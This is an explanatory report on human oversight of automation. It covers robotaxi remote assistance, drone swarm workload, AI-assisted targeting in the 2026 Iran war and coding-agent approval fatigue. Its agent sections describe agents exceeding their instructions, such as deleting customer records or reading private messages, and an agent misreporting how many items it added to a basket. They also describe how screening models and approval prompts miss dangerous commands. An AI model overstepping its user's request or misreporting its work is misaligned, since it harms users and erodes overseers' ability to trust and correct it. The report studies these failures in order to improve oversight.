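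Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. The senator's staff ask whether the agent had an American licence and whether delay played a part, but they have no evidence for either. The case matters more as evidence against the companies' assurance that their software will reject dangerous advice. Software can reject an instruction to drive into a cyclist that its sensors detect, but it requests help when it can't interpret a scene reliably, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

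The critics are most justified in asking for more information. Waymo argues that publishing the number of requests would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, which may be true. Some of what the companies do disclose is of limited use. Motional, for example, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% now, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen. A company could instead publish how long its cars waited for an answer in the worst hour of each month, which would reveal much less about its software and be more useful to a fire department.

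### Plans for massed drones

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring together the US military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, although a command of this kind requires legislation.

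The officials also planned to instruct the armed services by 4 December on career fields for robotics. Doing this early is sensible because the military had no job classification for swarm operators when the OFFSET team published its paper in 2023. The team expected existing specialists, such as soldiers who flew single drones, to do the work.

Basing the number of operators on the average workload would leave too few for the busiest phases. Cummings and colleagues point out that drones on a bombing mission need little attention while they cruise or circle and much more as they approach and attack. Suppose each drone can fly unattended for ten minutes on the way to the target but only 30 seconds during the attack, and each interaction always takes 30 seconds. The fan-out falls from 21 to 2. Ten people could supervise 200 drones on the way to the target, but the attack would require 100 people.

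A taxi company can share its staff between cities, because a power cut in San Francisco does not affect cars in Phoenix, but drones that attack together all need help in the same few minutes. An enemy can also cause this surge in requests on purpose, by putting out decoys that the software can't classify, or jam the radio link so that no help arrives. Most of Waymo's stranded cars could wait safely for an answer, although they held up the traffic behind them, while a drone in the air can wait only as long as its battery lasts.

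Group commands like those in OFFSET could reduce the work of moving drones and searching an area. They help much less with deciding whether a particular vehicle is a missile launcher or an ambulance, because someone has to look at each one. If 100 drones each propose a target and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all will take one person 50 minutes. If the attack has to happen within five minutes, that person has only three seconds per target.

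Commanders in that position will be tempted to approve targets in batches or to let the drones attack unless someone objects. Either would let one person nominally supervise more drones, but with less scrutiny of each attack. The alternative is to launch no more drones than the people on duty can supervise in the busiest few minutes. Those people would then have little to do for most of the mission, and commanders would have to resist cutting their number.

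## AI advice in targeting and intelligence during the Iran war, 2026

An operator who has three seconds to approve a drone's target can do little except trust the software. Intelligence analysts and military planners usually have longer. The AI they use suggests a target or drafts a report, and people decide whether to act. But in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, people acted on false information at least twice. US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. They also appear to have hit a primary school in Minab because their targeting data was out of date, though AI's part in that strike is still unclear.

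The main targeting tool in the war was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a program that combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports, suggests targets, and helps staff rank them and choose weapons. Maven also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

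### A false report about a Chinese ship

An intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026 claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, according to CNN reporting summarised in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard official report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report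 more closely and found the mistake. They called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. It is also not publicly known why officials rechecked the report. If the military always does so before a boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late, but if one official just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

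The analyst had the best chance of catching the error, by asking which item on the manifest supported the chatbot's conclusion and then looking it up elsewhere. People who received the finished report had less information. The report came in a format that commanders were used to trusting, and its recipients evidently did not know at first that a chatbot had identified the cargo, which left them in much the same position as the captains of the two Aegis cruisers. If they had known this and had a copy of the manifest, any of them could have asked a specialist to identify the cargo before aircraft took off.

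As on the *Vincennes*, extra reviewers help only if they check for themselves. If three officials each catch half of all errors and check independently, one error in eight gets past all three. If they all read only the same finished report, as many as half could get through.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where its data came from. Keating calls the ship report an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but the term fits only if the analyst had evidence against the chatbot's answer, and nobody has said whether the analyst did. If the manifest contained only a technical name that the analyst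 didn't recognise, the analyst's mistake was trusting the answer without checking it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school at about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Just Security, a legal website, identifies them as US Navy Tomahawk cruise missiles and describes three impacts. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room, which the second missile hit. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had earlier reported at least 175 deaths.

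The school stood in a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a branch of the country's armed forces. In March two sources told Reuters (2026) that the strike might have resulted from outdated targeting data. Albergotti reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that Iranian business listings mentioned the school.

Former military leaders explained to Albergotti how such a site normally becomes a target. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers confirm that each target is still legitimate. If they notice something odd, they can request a detailed software comparison of old and new satellite images.

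Later reports describe two more chances to catch the error. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the strike location years earlier. According to that report, others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share information. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (The New Arab, 2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency".

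| Stage | What could have revealed the school | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the site, years earlier | New walls and a separate entrance | An analyst noticed changes, but others missed the note |
| Upkeep of the target list | Business listings or an internet search | Analysts missed the school or failed to add it to the database |
| Alerts about old intelligence | The date of the last check | Officials ignored the warnings |
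| Review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Old and new satellite images side by side | It is unclear whether anyone compared them |
| Final approval | The analyst's note and the age of the data | It is unclear what the person approving the strike could see |

The person who gave final approval could have caught the error only with information from the earlier stages. An old picture of a military compound does not show that part of it has since become a school, however long someone looks at it.

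The pace of the campaign is only a partial explanation. If an analyst needs two hours to recheck a site, 50 analysts can recheck 1,000 sites in five eight-hour days. That is hard to fit into the last two days before an attack, but easy to do much earlier for fixed sites on a list that the military has kept for decades.

The Pentagon had also cut some of the staff and procedures meant to address this problem. A 2022 strategy called for mapping civilians' locations in real time and analysing risks more closely before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended that programme in 2025. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that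 the old policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. This seems likely for Minab, because mapping the civilians around a target would probably reveal a school.

### Whether Maven proposed the target

Early accounts mostly cleared AI of causing the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. They said Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists and said the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets.

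Other reports describe a larger role for Maven in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

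These accounts can all be true. People may have left an outdated entry on Central Command's list, and Maven may then have ranked it, matched it with a missile and passed it on for approval. Maven supported so many of the strikes that it probably handled this target at some point, but no public evidence shows that it proposed the school as a target. In March, Central Command would not discuss AI's role. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike.

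Automation bias is a doubtful explanation for Minab. If CNN's sources are right, a computer correctly warned that the intelligence was old, and people ignored it. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, that is closer to disuse than to misuse. People relied too much on an old database entry that other people had written.

### Experiments on automation bias

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured the effect in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They had 80 students do a simulated flight task that included watching gauges for events that needed a response. Half had a computer aid that also monitored the gauges, pointed out events and recommended responses. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right.

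Students who had the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. Missing an event because the aid didn't flag it is an error of omission. The aid also sometimes recommended the wrong action, and students followed that advice about 65% of the time even though the gauges contradicted it, which is an error of commission. The students could have avoided both kinds of error by looking at the gauges, but the people approving the strike at Minab may not have had a current picture to look at.

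In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested people on a task closer to targeting. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

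People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers trust AI more without making them better at judging it. But the researchers randomly assigned only the advice, so people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways that explain the result. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

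Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school on language models, the kind of tool that the ship analyst used. The research found that people using these models spend less and less time checking the results. They sometimes rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". If analysts do this at work, teaching them to recognise a chatbot's errors will not be enough.

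### Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation of Lavender, a system it said the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Six anonymous intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. The army had checked a sample by hand, found that about 10% were errors, and approved the system for wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and being little more than a stamp of approval.

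At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 10% were errors, the system would have wrongly marked 3,700 people. The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man. That could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had confused a fighter with a male relative or a man of the same name.

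The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

In both accounts, software brings information together and a person makes the decision. The accounts differ on whether the software marked people as suspects and how carefully anyone checked. The army's rule does not establish how careful the checks were, because officers under pressure may not follow it. The officers' account is detailed, but it comes from six people whom outsiders cannot question. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and how many they rejected, would be better evidence than either account. A high approval rate alone would be weak evidence of careless checking, since reviewers should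 approve most of the targets on a good list.

Lavender and Maven also raise different problems for the people checking them. A current photograph can show that an entry about a building is outdated, but verifying whether a particular man belongs to an armed group is much harder, and 20 seconds is unlikely to be enough even for a careful analyst.

### Speed, smaller staffs and human error

Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that AI sorted through data far faster than people could to flag potential targets in Iran. Albergotti writes that Maven reduces hours or days of work to minutes. This speed can matter a great deal for moving targets, such as a missile launcher that may be gone before staff finish their analysis.

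AI may also allow a much smaller staff. Emelia Probasco (2024) studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in *Building the Tech Coalition*. The corps reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell of roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps made this comparison itself, based on exercises. If it is right, each person also handles 100 times as many targets, so the army could use some of the staff this frees up to check them.

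People make terrible mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching. Ramos gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He opposes letting machines decide whom to shoot, but thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped.

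Albergotti similarly argues that AI can take in far more information than people can, and that an internet search could have revealed the school in Minab. This is a good reason to use AI to check target lists for mistakes, but a weaker defence of the system as the military used it, because the forces already had advanced AI and still hit the school.

People with automation bias may still do better with advice than without it. At the rate of Skitka's students, people working alone would miss 3% of 1,000 events, or 30. If an aid flagged 95% of the events, and people responded to all of those but missed 41% of the other 50, they would miss about 20. If the aid flagged only 90%, they would miss 41. At these rates, the aid reduces the number of missed events only if it flags more than about 93% of them. This calculation leaves out the errors people make by following bad advice.

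There is little evidence that military AI is this good. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the AI was introduced, but AI may not have been the cause, since other things about the campaign may also have changed.

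Even an accurate system can lead to more deaths if it makes strikes easier. If one strike in 100 hits the wrong place, commanders who carry out 1,000 strikes make 10 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but they use the time it saves to carry out 3,000 strikes, they make 15. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

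### Changes since Minab, and what might work

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Keating reports that Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection as partly a response to politics in a divided Washington. This is a reason to want independent tests of the upgrade, though it does not make the upgrade a bad one. No such tests seem to be public.

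An automatic second check is useful if it uses new information, such as this month's satellite pictures or a search of public records. If the software rereads the same outdated database, it will probably find the same military compound. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up work on civilian harm after cutting the staff who did it. The assistant might help a team of ten check more sites, but Central Command has one person left doing this work, so it is more likely to replace checks that people used to make.

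Showing the source and age of data is an obvious remedy, and some evidence supports showing people how reliable advice is. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave pilots a simulated aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continual updates on the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and they were more likely to change what they were doing when its advice was wrong. Labeling the ship report to show that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have worked similarly.

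Minab suggests that a label is not enough when people are in a hurry. A list compiled over decades will have many old entries, but few of those sites will have become schools. Suppose 600 of 1,000 entries carry an alert and six of those sites have changed to civilian use. The other 99% of the alerts would be for sites that had not changed to civilian use, and officials may learn to dismiss alerts, as the depot guard did. A firmer rule would keep an old entry off the strike list until someone had rechecked it. At two hours each, rechecking 600 entries would take 1,200 hours, so commanders would have to start early or strike fewer targets.

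Another remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first, in an experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. These methods reduced over-reliance on wrong AI advice more than explaining the advice did, but did not eliminate it. People also liked them less, so a busy staff would be tempted to drop them. For the ship, a second analyst could have identified the cargo from the manifest without seeing the chatbot's answer. For Minab, a reviewer would have needed a new picture of the site, because an independent judgement based on the old one would probably have been wrong too.

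Training and extra approvers look less promising by themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that the bias affects teams as well as individuals. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

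The military could test its reviewers by adding known mistakes, such as a school with an outdated military label, to target lists in exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch at different speeds. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

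## People approving the actions of software agents

An AI agent carries out tasks itself, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions leaves its user to act on the answers. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program or booking a trip, and it edits files, runs commands or clicks through websites until it finishes. The user supervises the agent and can approve or reject a step it asks to take, or interrupt it while it works.

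Much of the evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from programmers. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that the agent originally asked by default before every command and file change. This put the user in the loop, while users who switch these requests off are on the loop.

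### Sixty requests in an afternoon

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a billing program charges some customers twice. The agent first asks to run the program's tests, and the programmer reads the command, recognises it and approves. The agent then alternates between changing a line of code and rerunning the tests, asking for approval each time. By the thirtieth request, the programmer has approved the same test command a dozen times without any trouble and is answering email in between. Request 47 would delete a folder of customer records that the agent has mistaken for test data, but it appears in the same box as the others, and the programmer approves it within a second.

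Approval fatigue occurs when people stop paying close attention to what they approve because they have to approve so much. Even at 16 seconds each, reading 60 requests takes a programmer 16 minutes, and each request interrupts something else. Most requests are harmless, so a programmer who stops reading them saves time, usually without bad consequences.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' requests for approval. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. In a follow-up survey, about a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, since people don't always notice such a change.

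*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even a careful user might have approved it.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests probably deserve approval, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, and takes the difference as a sign that they approve permission requests reflexively. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a plan contains more to disagree with and a user may reject one just to add a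 detail.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users. A turn here is the work done from a user's message until the agent next stops.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Other kinds of agent also had short runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Long unattended runs are probably more common now. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off.

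### Complacency or a better way to supervise

Experienced users may have grown complacent, like the people in the flight simulator who stopped checking an automatic monitor. Or they may have sensibly switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic gives the second explanation, and the rise in interruptions seems to support it.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. People who have switched off approval requests can stop a bad step only by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections. Turns without requests may also contain more steps, and so more reasons to interrupt. Because the figures are averages, the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who let the agent act without asking.

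For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. When asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching seems mainly to keep the work on course. It is less useful against a deletion, which may finish before anyone can react.

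The same survey gives some evidence of complacency. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, only slightly fewer than the 67% of other developers who did. Those who gave agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received. Even among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. But these figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is not a mistake.

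An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* fits both descriptions. He usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, so he cannot be watching any of them closely. But he goes back to checking the agent's work himself when it reviews code for other teams, a distinction that a complacent supervisor would be unlikely to make.

### Tests with planted errors

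A better test would give new and experienced users the same harmful steps and faulty results, let them work in their usual way, and count how many each group catches before the damage becomes permanent. Catching an error could mean rejecting a request, interrupting the agent or finding the problem afterwards. Experienced users should catch fewer errors than new users if they are complacent, but at least as many of the serious ones if they have moved to a better method. No study described here has run exactly this test, but two come close.

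Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

About five in six testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue is only part of the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Those who had reached 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, because it was about to make an automatic alternative the default. Still, these weaknesses would have to be very large for a reliable safeguard to produce a figure as low as 13.6%.

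The experiment suggests that experienced users who stopped approving each step gave up fairly weak protection, though it did not measure how well people catch errors by watching and interrupting. Even if these users watch poorly, their choice can be sensible as long as something else blocks the dangerous steps.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people check a coding agent's finished work. Some of the programs had faults that the supplied checks did not reveal, and participants fixed only 28 of these 71 faults. Python beginners fixed 17% and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, but experience with agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that experienced users had not learned where to look for faults, although a study of 36 people could have missed a modest benefit.

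Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed the fault, so asking users is unlikely to show whether they supervise well. A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

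### Fewer and weightier requests

One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, from modelling rather than a study of reviewers, that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person is less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer tires. In Anthropic's experiment, keeping everyone at the early stage of a session might have raised the overall share of dangerous commands caught from 13.6% to about 17%, which is still far too low.

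People who have fewer requests to approve also don't necessarily pay more attention to the ones that remain. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

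| How the agent got permission | Average requests per person | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model cleared some routine actions | 10 | 54% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions when the agent asked. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since few people would mind an agent calling the airport to confirm a flight. A session of 18 actions may also be too short for fatigue to matter. But the result is a reason not to judge a design by how few requests it makes.

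The timing of requests also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with agents on multi-step tasks. Confirming the work at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early check can stop a mistake from affecting later steps. Approving a plan is an early check, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with them.

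### Showing what an action will do

An agent's request for approval can be hard to judge even for an attentive person. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only if they know what the file contains.

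The researchers had 80 people make 12 decisions each, using one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
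| The same facts, organised around a summary of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the summary's advantage over the full log could be due to chance. The summary also took twice as long to judge as the short description. The programmer with 60 requests would spend 33 minutes reading instead of 16, which would probably bring the fatigue back.

A summary can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display of an agent's work and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. In an earlier test, an agent ordering a pizza with side dishes reported adding three items to the basket when it had added only two, and the participant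 believed the report. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by building their summary from a separate record of what the agent did.

### Undoing mistakes and screening routine steps

Reversible actions need the least attention when a person approves them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where the task allows. If the agent in the billing example had moved the customer records to a recycle bin, the programmer could have missed request 47 and still restored them the next day. But someone would have to notice the loss in time, and some harms, such as a leaked password, can't be undone. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that each request show whether the user can undo the action, so that people know when to slow down.

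Automatic screening takes most routine decisions away from the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may read files and edit those within its project without the user's approval. A second model checks riskier steps against rules and the user's instructions, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode has been the default for individual and team subscribers since August 2026. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give approval fatigue as a reason for similar screening in Cursor, another coding tool.

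The screening blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% still got through. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In these misses, it had often detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

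Adding a person who clicks through every request would improve the screening very little. The screening missed 116 of the 1,053 commands in the experiment, and the testers caught only six of those. A person is more useful for decisions that depend on information the software does not have, such as whether a colleague still needs a folder. But if the screening blocks three steps in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and the user may not have followed the work for an hour. This is the out-of-the-loop problem again, and a short account of what the agent was trying to do would help the user more than another command to approve.

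Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If screening and recycle bins handled 57 of the programmer's 60 approval requests, the other three could each include a full summary of the consequences, and the programmer could review all three in less than two minutes. Occasionally planting an error in these requests would show whether the programmer was still reading them.

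## How human factors practitioners work, with an armed drone as the example

Human factors practitioners are mostly psychologists and engineers who study how people use machines. Some work for armed forces or government laboratories, like Hawley, who studied Patriot, and Lyons, who studied Auto-GCAS. Others work for manufacturers or consultancies. One of their standard techniques is to plant an error and count how many people catch it, as Anthropic did when it tested its paid testers.

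At the concept stage, human factors practitioners find out how people do a job now and which parts of it a machine could usefully take over. During design, they help decide what the screens show, what the controls do and how many people the system needs. They test prototypes with the kind of people who will use the finished system, and they help plan the training. Once the system is in service, they study what goes wrong.

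### A drone operator who loses her signal

A case study in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) follows a fictional soldier who flies small drones carrying explosive charges. The agency, which supports military cooperation within the European Union, wrote it partly to explain such systems to the public.

The soldier wears a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera. She is experienced, but this is only her third time in the field with a new model, which can track a vehicle and steer itself into it if jamming cuts the radio link. Because the headset hides her surroundings, a teammate watches the same video and looks out for enemy drones.

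The drone operator's task is to stop enemy armoured personnel carriers. She first has to fly over her own troops, where jamming often cuts the link. She must be certain the autonomous mode is off, because both sides use similar vehicles and the drone can't distinguish between them. When the carriers come into view, the drone starts tracking them. She could attack manually and risk losing the signal, or wait for the carriers to come closer, which may improve the signal but brings the drone nearer to her own troops. She could also switch on the autonomous mode, but the carriers are moving fast and raising clouds of dust.

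Her teammate reports that another operator has just lost the link while attacking by hand. She switches the mode on, her teammate checks that the carriers are still far from friendly forces, and she confirms the target. The picture cuts out several hundred metres short of the target. Her teammate, who can see the area through a second drone, tells her that the carrier has stopped, and she gets ready to fly the next drone.

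The operator is in the loop when she confirms the target, but once the picture cuts out, nobody is on the loop to supervise the drone. The agency calls this a "human-before-the-loop" approach, in which people have to settle the rules before the link fails. She had no estimate of how the drone would perform in dust, and one colleague's bad luck was weak evidence about her own chances of keeping the signal, so the hit does not show that she chose well.

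### Problems at each level, from the task to the law

The agency looks for effects at several levels of what it calls a socio-technical system, meaning the people, the machines and the institutions around them.

| Level | Expected benefit | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The drone steers the final approach faster and more precisely than a person | Dust or poor light may confuse it, and nobody can abort the attack |
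| Individual | The operator has less to do | She may not know which mode the drone is in, why the link failed or whether the attack is continuing |
| Team | Everyone shares a fuller picture | Troops are uneasy beneath an armed drone, and her requests for information distract other units |
| Organisation | Data from missions improve testing and training | Risks are harder to manage, and an operator may suffer lasting trauma after hitting her own side |
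| National, industrial and regulatory | Common standards are easier to maintain | It is unclear how much responsibility operators should carry, or who has authority when control passes to the machine |

Some of the benefits look doubtful. The agency suggests that such a system could attack only equipment and hold back when it detects people, but a personnel carrier usually has people inside. The agency also expects workload both to fall and to rise, which is possible because the operator has less steering to do in the final approach but more to work out after the picture disappears.

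Looking at several levels helps because a problem at one may have its best solution at another. To keep the drone from attacking friendly troops, an army could train operators to check the mode, fit a switch that is hard to press by accident, or plan flight paths that avoid its own positions. The agency also warns that an operator who kills comrades may become a "second victim", and asks armed forces to treat the event as a shared failure instead of blaming her alone. A working group wrote the case study without running an experiment or estimating how likely any of these problems are, so it is more useful as a list of things to investigate than as evidence about real drones.

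### Interviews, task analysis and function allocation

If an army brought in practitioners before this drone was built, they would start by interviewing people who fly existing drones. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for the US research organisation MITRE, describes how to do this. It recommends talking to at least three to five people in each role, for about 90 minutes each.

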